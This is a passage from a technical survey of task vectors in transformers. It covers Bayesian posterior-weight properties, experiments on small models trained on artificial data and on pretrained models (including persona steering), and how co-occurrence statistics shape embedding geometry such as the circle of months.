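| HHHH | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.99u | 5.55 |

The state moves along a line between −u and u and approaches one end as evidence accumulates. Yan and colleagues suggest that several kinds of data work like this, including rolls of biased dice, where each task is a die with its own probabilities, and Markov chains, where each task is a table of transition probabilities.

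### How the properties are related

P3 implies P2 because probabilities are never negative and always sum to one, but the converse is false. A model that always gave full weight to the likelier coin would satisfy P2 but not P3. After one head, its state would be u instead of 0.6u, and it would predict heads with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.68.

P1 implies P0 because of a basic fact about averages. Among all predictions of h_t that use only the task and the current token, the conditional average E[h_t | z, s_t] has the smallest mean squared error. The sum μ_t + θ_z + ν(s_t) is also a prediction of this kind, so

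E‖ε_t‖² ≤ E‖h_t − (μ_t + θ_z + ν(s_t))‖².

P1 requires the right side to approach zero, and the left side must then do the same.

P0 does not imply P1. For example, a model's state could be v when coin A lands heads or coin B lands tails, and −v otherwise. The coin and the latest toss determine the state exactly, so P0 holds. But the average state is 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v for both coins, so both task vectors are zero, even though anyone who knows the latest toss could tell from the hidden state which coin was tossed.

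Deriving P1 from P3 also requires the posterior to concentrate on the true task. As α_z(t) approaches 1, the other probabilities approach 0 and Σ α_k(t) θ_k approaches θ_z, which gives the formula in P1. P2 and P3 use "≈" without a stated tolerance, so the proof also requires the approximation error to vanish in long contexts. The two coins meet the concentration condition, since each toss adds an average of 0.83 to the log-odds of the coin being tossed. Xie and colleagues' inequality is a similar condition for prompts that differ from the training text.

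The condition would fail if later tosses stopped providing evidence about which coin was chosen, for example if a fair coin replaced either coin after ten tosses. The posterior would then stop changing before it reached certainty. A state that followed it would stay between the endpoints u and −u, so the average for coin A would fall short of u and the definition would give a vector that was too short.

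P2 and P3 also rule out some plausible mechanisms, as a different task vector helps to show. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains. In networks that had memorized the chains, the second attention layer averaged vectors λ for neighboring pairs of tokens:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), summed over the first n pairs.

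They call φ_n a task vector. When they replaced it with the φ_n from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed that other chain. A linear decoder also indicated that φ_n represents the posterior and not just the pair frequencies. But φ_n belongs to one sequence and changes with every token, whereas θ_k belongs to a task. In this respect φ_n is closer to Kwon and colleagues' vector, which they interpret as the latent concept the model infers from a given set of examples.

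A model whose state is the running average of its tosses, with heads counting as 1 and tails as −1, would satisfy P0 and P1 but not P2. In the long run this average settles at 0.6 for coin A and −0.6 for coin B, so these are the task vectors. After a single head the average is 1, which no weighted average of 0.6 and −0.6 can equal. The sequences H and HHT also have different averages, 1 and 1/3, although they give the same posterior. The networks that Gibson and colleagues trained learn more complicated pair vectors, but the example shows why convergence in long contexts is not evidence of Bayesian weights in short ones.

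### A state that is sufficient for Bayesian prediction

If a hidden state satisfies P3, can a transformer turn it into the right prediction? Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks are enough, using only their feed-forward networks. The formal theorem assumes that P3 holds exactly and that:

- A fixed linear map can remove the overall average μ_t without changing the task or token vectors.
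- The task vectors and token vectors are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others.
- Every token has at least some minimum probability in every task.
- The added blocks do not use layer normalization.

The first block has one unit for each pair of a task i and a token j. Linear independence lets the unit read α_i and the identity of the current token from the hidden state, and it computes

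max(0, α_i + [s_t = j] − 1),

where the bracket is 1 if j is the current token and 0 otherwise. The result is α_i for the current token and 0 for every other token. After heads, heads, tails, the two units for tails therefore have the values 0.8 and 0.2, and the two units for heads have the value 0. The network multiplies each value by that pair's probability of heads and adds the results, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

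The second block approximates the logarithm of each probability. This is necessary because the model's last operation, the softmax, exponentiates its input scores. The approximation can be as close as we like if the block has enough units.

The coin vectors u and −u are not linearly independent, since each is −1 times the other. To make them independent, the proof adds a constant vector c to both and subtracts it from the overall average. This changes the task vectors to c + u and c − u but leaves the hidden state the same. Therefore, only the differences between task vectors are unaffected by the choice of c.

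The theorem concerns expressivity, meaning what a network of this form could compute with suitable weights. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that training would find those weights or that a trained model's later layers work this way. It also does not show that P3 is necessary, because a network could compute the prediction from other encodings of the posterior. Linear independence requires the hidden state to have at least as many dimensions as there are tasks and tokens combined. A small model of dice with three tasks, six tokens and 128 dimensions meets this condition, but a language model with a few thousand dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens cannot.

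### Posterior or log-posterior?

Another natural encoding is the log-odds in the last column of the coin table. Bayesian updating is simplest in this form because each head adds 1.39 and each tail subtracts 1.39. But the log-odds grow by an average of 0.83 with every toss of coin A, so a state proportional to them would never settle, and the limit in the definition of θ_k would not exist. The task would have a direction in hidden-state space but no endpoint. Whether a model has task vectors in this sense therefore depends partly on how it encodes uncertainty.

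Several results favor logarithms. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, study a model's final hidden state f(x) for a context x, and assume that latent concepts c generate the text. They prove that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A [log P(c = c_i | x)] + b,

where the bracket lists the log-probabilities of all possible concepts, and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. One condition is that the context and the next token together almost determine the concept. The coins do not meet it after a few tosses, because one more toss cannot reveal which coin it is. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar result by assuming that the context alone leaves almost no uncertainty. Neither theorem conflicts directly with P3, which makes its most distinctive predictions when the task is still uncertain and which Yan and colleagues test mainly in middle layers.

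Evidence from steering is harder to reconcile with P3. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model an assistant's belief that it should act as a certain persona, such as a narcissist. Examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the prior probability, and the two effects add up in log-odds:

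log-odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the examples.

They fitted this model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to five sets of persona questions. For steering strengths they left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

If P3 described the steered layer, adding the same vector should change the log-odds by different amounts depending on the starting posterior. In the coin example, adding 0.2u at the start would raise the posterior for A from 0.5 to 0.6, an increase of 0.41 in log-odds. Adding 0.2u after one head would raise it from 0.8 to 0.9, an increase of 0.81. Adding 0.5u after one head would push the state beyond u, to a point that corresponds to no posterior. Bigelow and colleagues' additive model suggests that steering acts on something closer to log-odds. But they measured answers, and later layers could convert one encoding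 into another, so P3 might still hold elsewhere in the network.

Accurate predictions cannot show which encoding a network uses. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports small transformers that match exact posteriors to within a thousandth of a bit in controlled tests, but a network could achieve this with either encoding.

### Gaps in the definition

The four properties can hold even when all the task vectors are the same. If a model's hidden state is the same for every input, all its task vectors are zero, and P0 to P3 hold because any weighted average of zeros is zero. Yan and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring linear independence, but the definition does not. The definition could also require the K task vectors to span K − 1 dimensions after centering. The weights in P2 would then be unique, so comparing them with the posterior would be a real test.

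Tasks with several parts may violate even that condition. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied data from several hidden processes running in parallel. By analogy, suppose that a task combines one of three operations with one of three languages. A model could represent its beliefs about all nine combinations, which takes eight dimensions, or keep separate beliefs about the operation and the language, which takes two dimensions each. In general, parts with d_1, …, d_N states require

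(d_1 × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions jointly, or (d_1 − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) separately.

Keeping a separate belief about each part loses no information if the parts remain independent given the tokens so far. Otherwise, it loses information about which parts go together, as in "either French synonyms or Spanish antonyms".

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on data generated by five parts with three dimensions each. A joint representation of the parts needs 242 dimensions and a separate one needs 10. Each token encoded one combination of the parts' outputs, so the networks never received those outputs individually. During training, the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variance fell to about 10. When the parts were not fully independent, the networks still learned the separate form first and added dimensions gradually. If a language model represents operations and languages this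 way, each of its nine task vectors is the sum of one of three operation vectors and one of three language vectors. The hidden state then depends only on the probability of each operation and each language. Different sets of nine weights can produce the same hidden state, so there is no unique set to compare with the posterior.

There is also a mismatch between the definition and P1 when tasks have different token frequencies. Suppose that the coin model's state is u or −u for the coin, plus w after heads or −w after tails. The contributions add up perfectly, as P1 intends. But coin A produces more heads, so its average state is

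u + 0.8w − 0.2w = u + 0.6w.

By definition, this is the task vector for coin A, and P1 fails if we insert it into the formula. The plain average would even assign the vectors 0.6w and −0.6w to a model that remembers only the latest toss. We can fix this by averaging the states separately for heads and for tails, then weighting the two averages equally, which yields u. Yan and colleagues use this balanced average to analyze variance, but they use the plain average to extract their task vectors.

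### Which tasks, and which geometry?

Unlike the coin example, a language model has no agreed list of tasks. The vectors depend on that list, as the angles between centered vectors do, and also on how common each task is. They sum to zero when each is weighted by its task's frequency. Adding a third coin would change the vectors for A and B, but not the difference between them if the model stayed the same.

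The definition also doesn't settle whether different prompt formats count as the same task, but we can use P0 as a partial test. If we count antonyms as one task but the hidden state differs between open questions and multiple choice even in long contexts, the format remains in the residual ε_t and P0 fails. The cosines that Opiełka and colleagues measured would lead us to expect this. We could then split the task by format until P0 holds, but we would have two antonym vectors and no explanation of what they share.

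Some tasks also vary continuously. A coin could have any probability of heads between 0 and 1, so no finite list of vectors covers every case. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on smooth but curved surfaces in hidden-state space. An integral over task vectors could replace the sum in P2, but researchers would need a rule for estimating those vectors.

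According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is still an open question whether simplexes represent abstract features of ordinary text, such as the type of discourse. The paper also notes that a simplex shape can arise without any mixture of beliefs, when several of the model's features cover different regions of one variable. A triangle of hidden states is therefore weaker evidence of such a mixture than weights that follow a known posterior.

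P3 also does not determine how the task vectors are arranged. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the eight states of a hidden variable lay on a ring in a model's hidden states. A control model, trained on text in which the variable jumped uniformly between states, was also fairly good at inferring the current state but did not reproduce the order of the states around the ring. Two models can therefore have similar beliefs about the current state while their vectors for the possible states form different shapes.

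The definition does not determine angles or lengths, so claims about them still require choosing an inner product. But if we change coordinates by multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, each task vector θ_k becomes Aθ_k, and all four properties remain true with the same weights.

The definition also doesn't require the vectors to affect the model's output. In the earlier three-number example, it selects (1, 0, 5), although the last number has no effect on the output. Researchers therefore still have to intervene on the hidden states to find out whether the model uses these vectors.

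## Do trained models satisfy the definition?

Small transformers trained on simple artificial data mostly satisfy the definition in their middle layers. Changing the task part of their hidden states changes their predictions roughly as the definition implies. In pretrained language models, hidden states move toward task vectors as examples accumulate, but some of this movement is slower than an ideal observer's would be. Nobody knows the true posterior over tasks in these models.

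### Three kinds of artificial data

Yan and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of data, with three tasks in each:

- In the dice data, each task is a six-sided die with its own probabilities, and a sequence is a series of rolls.
- In the Markov data, each task is a table that gives the probabilities of the next token for each of six current tokens.
- In the regression data, each task is a list w of six weights. The model sees inputs x, each followed by w·x plus noise, and has to predict the next output.

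The dice and Markov transformers had six layers and 128-dimensional hidden states, and the regression transformer had 16 layers. Each took between ten minutes and an hour to train on one consumer graphics card. Because the researchers chose the tasks, they could calculate the exact posterior after every token. They estimated each task vector by averaging hidden states late in the sequences, where the posterior is close to certain.

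### What the task and the token explain

Properties P0 and P1 concern long contexts. To test them, Yan and colleagues sorted the hidden states at the last position into cells, one for each combination of task and current token. With three tasks and six tokens, there are 18 cells. The variance of the hidden states then splits into four parts:

total = task + token + interaction + unexplained.

The unexplained part is the variation within cells, which P0 requires to be zero. The interaction is the variation between cells that the sum of one task effect and one token effect doesn't account for, and P1 requires it to be zero too. In the earlier example, where the state is v when coin A lands heads or coin B lands tails, and −v otherwise, the interaction would be 100%.

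The table gives the unexplained part as a share of the total variance and the interaction as a share of the variance between cells.

| Data and measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, unexplained | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Dice, interaction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Markov, unexplained | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
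| Markov, interaction | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

A similar analysis of the regression model left 4% to 8% unexplained, and the interaction rose from less than 0.1% in layer 4 to 12% in layer 14.

P0 therefore holds well, but we can learn little about the task from this in the earliest layers. A hidden state in those layers consists largely of the current token's vector, so the token alone can explain most of it. In the Markov model, Yan and colleagues regressed the hidden states on the task, the current token and the model's output scores. In layers 0 and 1, the task explained only 3–5% of the variance that the other two did not explain. It explained about 70% in layers 2 and 3, and about 42% by layer 5.

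P1 fails in the last layers on Markov chains because the next token depends jointly on the task and the current token, and a hidden state close to the output has to contain that joint information. The next roll of a die does not depend on the current roll, so a model can predict it from the task alone. The correct prediction for a Markov chain is itself an interaction in the statistical sense, although Yan and colleagues concluded that the late interaction is not "a genuine task-token interaction" after finding that the output scores account for most of it. For almost any set of Markov chains, P1 should fail near the output of a model that predicts well, so a definition that includes P1 has to specify the layers where it applies.

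Yan and colleagues also tested chains with a longer memory, in which the next token depends on the last three and the vocabulary has eight tokens. The task and the current token leave 79% of the variance unexplained, while the task and the last three tokens leave only 6%. The 6% may overstate how well the model fits the definition, because three tokens can form 512 different windows. If this test used 1,024 sequences per task, as the main tests did, each window would have about two sequences on average, and the average of so few states fits them closely whatever the model does.

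### Do the weights match the posterior?

To test P2, Yan and colleagues found the weighted average of the three task vectors that came closest to each hidden state, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. Together with the overall average and the token's vector, this weighted average reproduced the hidden states almost perfectly in most layers and positions. The fit was worse early in the sequences and in late layers. In the last two Markov layers, R² (the share of variance explained) leveled off at 0.60 and 0.52.

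These values should be compared with a baseline, because the token's vector explains much of the variance by itself. In layer 3 of the Markov model, the real task vectors gave an R² of 0.90, while random vectors of the same length gave 0.58. The real vectors explained about three quarters of the variance that the random ones left unexplained. This is still strong support for P2, but the task vectors may contribute little to the R² of 0.52 in the last layer.

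The evidence for P3 is stronger. In the same layer, the task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at essentially every position, compared with 72% of positions for random vectors. The Hellinger distance between the weights and the posterior averaged 0.11, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With two tasks, posterior probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 are about that far from weights of 0.66 and 0.34. The weights also followed the posterior when they were allowed to be negative, so the non-negativity constraint did not create the match.

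In the last layers, the weights followed the posterior even more closely, although the Markov hidden states there fit the formula poorly. P3 is defined to include P2, but this test only compares the weights with the posterior. It can succeed when the posterior is easy to read from the hidden state, even if the state also contains much else.

Yan and colleagues then replaced their averages with other estimators of the task vectors. Diagonal linear discriminant analysis rescales each coordinate by how much it varies within a task. The two versions of principal component analysis (PCA) find the main directions of variation and group the hidden states into three clusters without using task labels. One version first removes the effect of the current token. The last column gives results from the intervention described below. Lower is better, and the result without intervention is 0.23.

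| Estimator in the Markov model | Knows the tasks? | Fit (R²) | Distance from posterior | Divergence after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per task | Yes | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.062 |
| Discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.90 | 0.10 | not given |
| PCA, token removed | No | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.063 |
| PCA, token not removed | No | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors | – | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.223 |

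The clusters matched the tasks perfectly, so the division into tasks is present in the hidden states and was not imposed by the researchers' labels. Removing the token's effect matters more in other models. In one that also saw 64 rarer tasks during training, PCA identified the most likely task at 99% of positions with this step but only 51% without it.

This agreement does not resolve the differences between extraction methods for language models, because these estimators all use the same hidden states from the same sequences. Function vectors, for example, use the outputs of selected attention heads instead.

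### Inserting a chosen mixture

A match between weights and posterior does not show that later layers use the weights. To find out, Yan and colleagues drew random target weights α*₁, α*₂ and α*₃ and replaced the task part of the hidden state at every position:

h′ = μ + Σ α*_k θ_k + (I − P)(h − μ).

Here μ is the average hidden state, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the plane of the three task vectors. The rest of the hidden state, (I − P)(h − μ), stays as it was. If the later layers read the weights as probabilities, the model should now predict

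Σ α*_k P(next token | task k, current token).

With the intervention, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from this prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In regression, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. This suggests that these models' later layers approximately compute the right mixture, whereas the theorem in the previous section showed only that this is possible.

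Two results suggest that the models use the whole mixture of tasks rather than only the task with the largest weight. In the Markov test, inserting the mixture left a divergence of 0.062, compared with 0.092 for inserting only the vector of the task with the largest weight. Yan and colleagues also calculated the errors of an ideal predictor that always picks the likeliest task. Its errors were largest when the weights were nearly equal, where picking one task discards the most information, whereas the models given a mixture had low errors throughout. These results also favor probabilities over log-odds as the encoding in these models, since the researchers used probabilities as the weights.

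Another possibility is that any three vectors in the same plane would work. Yan and colleagues kept the plane but changed which point in it represented which task.

| Vectors used in the Markov model | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.233 |
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| Rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two tasks swapped | 0.143 |
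| All three tasks reassigned | 0.198 |
| Random rotations (average of 12) | 0.143 |

Even swapping two tasks reduced the divergence by 39%, although Yan and colleagues write that the wrong vectors "fail to steer". This is probably because an undisturbed model is usually almost certain of one task, so moving it to nearly any mixture brings it closer to a random target. Inserting equal weights every time would be a useful baseline. Still, the correct vectors reduced the divergence by 73%, and the error grew steadily as the vectors moved away from the correct ones.

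These controls partly address the worry about interventions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found directions that change a model's output through a route it does not normally use, but they searched for directions with that effect. Here the definition fixes the vectors before the intervention, and theory predicts the whole output distribution for each mixture. An intervention that worked through such a route would be unlikely to match so many predictions. However, the intervention cannot show that every component of a task vector matters, because the later layers may not use some of them.

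### Word tasks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 word tasks from the function-vector experiments of Todd, Li and colleagues, including antonyms, past tense, translation and country capitals. Each task had an unnatural variant that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. Some variants change the input word, for example by doubling it ("run" becomes "runrun"), and others require the answer to be spelled backward.

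Each prompt contained 20 examples and a query. The researchers computed the task vectors from 100 prompts per task and measured how much of the hidden state on new prompts lay in the space of the 12 vectors (R²). In every model, R² was highest between 41% and 71% of the way through the layers. The table shows six of the models at their best layer. A negative R² means the fit was worse than using the average hidden state.

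| Model | Depth of best layer | R², word tasks | R², variants | R², ordinary prose | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54% | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61% | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 80% |

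Gemma-3-4B is the exception, because its hidden states on the variants also lie largely in the task space. But so do its hidden states on ordinary prose, which contains no task. The variants are only 0.04 above prose, about as small a difference as in the other models, so much of the anomaly seems to come from a large component that Gemma's hidden states share regardless of input. The word tasks also stand out less in Gemma, at 0.32 above prose compared with 0.47 to 0.79 in the other models. Yan and colleagues offer no explanation, though they note that Gemma is the only model in the set that also processes images.

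In the accuracy column, Llama-3-8B gets only 8% of first tokens right on the median task despite showing the expected geometry, while Gemma has the highest accuracy and the least typical geometry. Either first-token scoring understates what some models can do, or a model can have the geometry and still do the task badly.

Yan and colleagues also expressed each hidden state as a weighted combination of five task vectors. After one example, the largest weight was on the right task no more often than chance in any model. After four examples it was on the right task at least 97% of the time, and after 20 it always was, with an average weight of 0.94 to 0.96. The 20-example result is close to guaranteed, because they built the vectors from prompts with 20 examples, and new prompts of the same kind should land near the same average. The results with fewer examples are more informative, and the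 one-example result is not what P3 predicts. A single pair such as "dog: chien" rules out most of the alternatives, so an ideal observer would do much better than chance.

The low R² for the variants also may not mean that they are unusual, because an ordinary word task missing from the 12 might fall mostly outside the space of those tasks too. Fitting each of the 12 with the other 11 would show how unusual the variants are.

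### Personas and accumulating evidence

The closest approach to a test of P3 in a pretrained model builds on the work of Bigelow and colleagues, whose additive model of steering and examples appeared in the previous section. They used sets of 1,000 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each set written to reveal one persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. A prompt contained N questions, from 0 to 128, with the answers that the persona would give. The researchers then recorded the probability that the model would also answer the next question as the persona would. In some runs they steered the model at one layer with strength m. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

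log-odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α).

The number b describes the model's initial belief, a describes the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly evidence accumulates. A positive α makes later examples count for less. Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero after 16 examples, because √16 = 4. With m = 1, nine examples are enough. The predicted and actual crossing points had a correlation of 0.97 for steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fit.

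The formula also worked for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. It failed under very strong steering, when answers fell to chance, and steering had no clear effect in a few models, such as Phi-4-mini. The researchers fitted all four numbers separately for each persona and model, using averages over 100 prompts. The formula therefore describes the shape of the learning curve well, but the fit does not test the model's beliefs against an independently known posterior. Other processes also produce S-shaped curves.

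One of Bigelow and colleagues' side experiments provides some evidence against P2, which requires the same task vectors at every context length. A steering vector computed from prompts that already contained one example had a sharply different direction from the one computed without examples.

Bigelow and colleagues inferred beliefs from answers, whereas Yan and colleagues read them from hidden states. Each of their prompts listed N first-person statements by one persona and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They took the layer 6 hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of that line and expressed it as a weighted combination of three persona vectors. The table shows the average weights for lists of psychopathic statements.

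| Statements in the prompt | Weight on psychopathy | Weight on interest in science | Weight on agreeableness | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The design largely fixes both ends of the rise from one third to 0.95, even though the rise looks like a posterior approaching certainty. With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so every weight has to be one third. With 128 statements, the prompts have the same length as those that produced the persona vectors, so their hidden states should be close to those vectors.

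Between the two ends, the weight rises far more slowly than an ideal observer's posterior would. If each psychopathic statement were only twice as likely to come from a psychopath as from either of the other personas, the posterior would be 0.89 after four statements and above 0.9999 after 16. The measured weights are 0.50 and 0.60. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues allows for such slow learning by discounting later examples, but P3 refers to the true posterior, so a discounted belief would not satisfy it. The fit is also poor for most of the range, with an R² of only 0.16 after 16 statements.

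Yan and colleagues then mixed statements from two personas in lists of 32. They report that the weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements, and present this as evidence of graded beliefs. A true posterior would instead change abruptly near an even split, because each surplus statement multiplies the odds. A linear rise would suggest that the hidden state averages the content of the statements, unless the model treats a blend of two personas as a separate persona. The reported correlation of 0.985 can't distinguish a linear rise from an abrupt change, because a jump from 0 to 1 at an even split would have a correlation of 0.965 across the seven shares they tested.

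Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results, with a final weight of 0.955. Separation was clearest at layer 1, the output of the model's first block, which also seems early for an inference about personality. Yan and colleagues reply that one attention layer is enough to pool evidence from statements whose order does not matter. That is true, but one layer is also enough to compute a simple average of the words.

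In a version with five personas and the original question format, the weight on the correct persona in Llama rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 as the number of examples increased. This weight had a correlation of 0.92 with the log-odds of the persona's answer. That connects the hidden states to behavior, though two quantities that both rise with the number of examples are usually correlated.

### The missing posterior

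Yan and colleagues call the persona result qualitative evidence because a pretrained model has no known list of tasks and no known prior. Researchers can get around this by planting a task in the training text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* did this with an eight-state variable, by steering the language model that wrote the text. The researchers knew how the variable moved between states, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at each token. They fitted a linear map from a student model's hidden states to these beliefs on 4,000 documents and tested it on 1,000 more. The map recovered a noisier version of the ideal beliefs. This is the best available evidence for posteriors in realistic text, but like the earlier regressions on belief states, the experiment does not test whether task vectors can reproduce the hidden state.

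Searches for existing structure in pretrained models have found less. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* looked for groups of features that form a simplex, then tested whether positions within it predict the text and whether changing them affects the output. Only one cluster passed both kinds of test. *The Shape of Beliefs* found that the surface representing a distribution's mean and spread is not a simple sum of one curve for each. This counts against extending P1's additive form to such beliefs, although the experiments covered only numerical data. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looks in larger models for a looser pattern seen in small ones, in which the information attention heads pass on is arranged by how uncertain the prediction is. Such a pattern would not establish that each task has its own vector.

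The choice of layers also favors the definition. Yan and colleagues used the layer where the task vectors fitted best for the 12-model comparison, and the layer where the personas were furthest apart for the persona test. This matters little for the final persona weight, which was still 0.925 in layer 12. But a good fit at the best of about 30 layers is weaker evidence than one at a layer chosen in advance. All 12 models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Bigelow and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion parameters, but examined only its answers.

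Yan and colleagues' evidence from pretrained models is also purely observational, as they acknowledge. But the mixture intervention does not require a known posterior, so researchers could insert equal parts of the antonym and French vectors into a language model and compare its output with the average of its predictions after 20 antonym examples and after 20 French examples. If the output matched the predictions for only one task, or for neither, the model would not be using the weights as probabilities.

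## How does the training data shape the geometry?

For individual words, researchers can derive parts of the geometry from the training text. Months that are close in the calendar appear together more often, and this is enough to make simple language models arrange the months in a circle. Large models show the same circle. For tasks, the evidence comes mostly from small models trained on artificial data. Whether a model relies on task vectors depends on the number of training tasks and the amount of data for each, but also on the prompt format, the model's depth and the training objective.

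### From word counts to a circle of months

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings. These are older, simpler models, such as word2vec, that give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words appear near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear together in a short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the separate words. The strength of their association is

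M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

This value is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work had shown that training a word embedding amounts to finding the main patterns (eigenvectors) in the table of all these values. Each word's vector has one coordinate per pattern, which is the word's entry in that eigenvector multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength (its eigenvalue).

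The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means that M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. January and March, for example, have the same association as June and August. A smaller case with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose M is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighboring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. After we subtract the average vector, three coordinates remain.

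| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| Summer | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 |

The first two coordinates place the seasons around a circle in the right order, and the third alternates between high and low from one season to the next. The circle has the larger eigenvalue (3, compared with 1 for the alternation) because neighboring seasons are more strongly associated than opposite ones.

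Karkada and colleagues prove that this works for any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The coordinates come in pairs of cosines and sines, which complete one, two, three or more cycles per year. In real text, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The nth pair then has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ measures how far the association extends. The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle.

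The theorem assumes that the symmetry is exact, that the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce all of M, and that M has no negative eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues show that their predictions still hold without the last condition. The predicted shapes closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

This theory predicts the angles between vectors, even though a language model's training objective does not single out an inner product. It can because it describes the vectors that training finds in one kind of model, rather than all the vectors that would fit the data equally well. Rotating the whole space would still leave the predicted angles unchanged.

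### Deleting the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues removed all the month–month values from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table covering 25,000 words, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, so the circle does not depend only on how often pairs of months appear together. The plot left out May, presumably because "may" is also a verb. The products of the months' vectors also came close to the deleted values.

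This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year acts as a latent variable that affects all these words, and the seasonal pattern strengthens in proportion to their number. The months account for only 12 × 12 = 144 entries in the table, so removing them barely disturbs the pattern. In another test, a few highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

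This result supports defining representations through latent variables. The circle reflects a variable that never appears explicitly in the text, and it does not depend on any particular pair of words.

### Timelines, maps and trees

Historical years do not wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them instead of a loop. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the year from this curve. Each additional wave improves the approximation to a straight timeline, and with r coordinates the squared error shrinks as 1/r. For positions on a map, the squared error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√r. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, which rules out an exact formula, but numerical calculations predict that the main directions vary slowly across the map. Karkada and colleagues found such directions in word embeddings and in a large language model.

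Other kinds of latent variable lead to other shapes. Korchinski and colleagues showed in 2025 that discrete attributes such as gender produce the familiar parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart apply the same method to categories. They assume that the association between two words falls with the number of steps between them in WordNet, the database of word meanings that Park and colleagues had used. One of their examples has seven words:

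- "organism" at the top
- "plant" and "animal" below it
- "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal"

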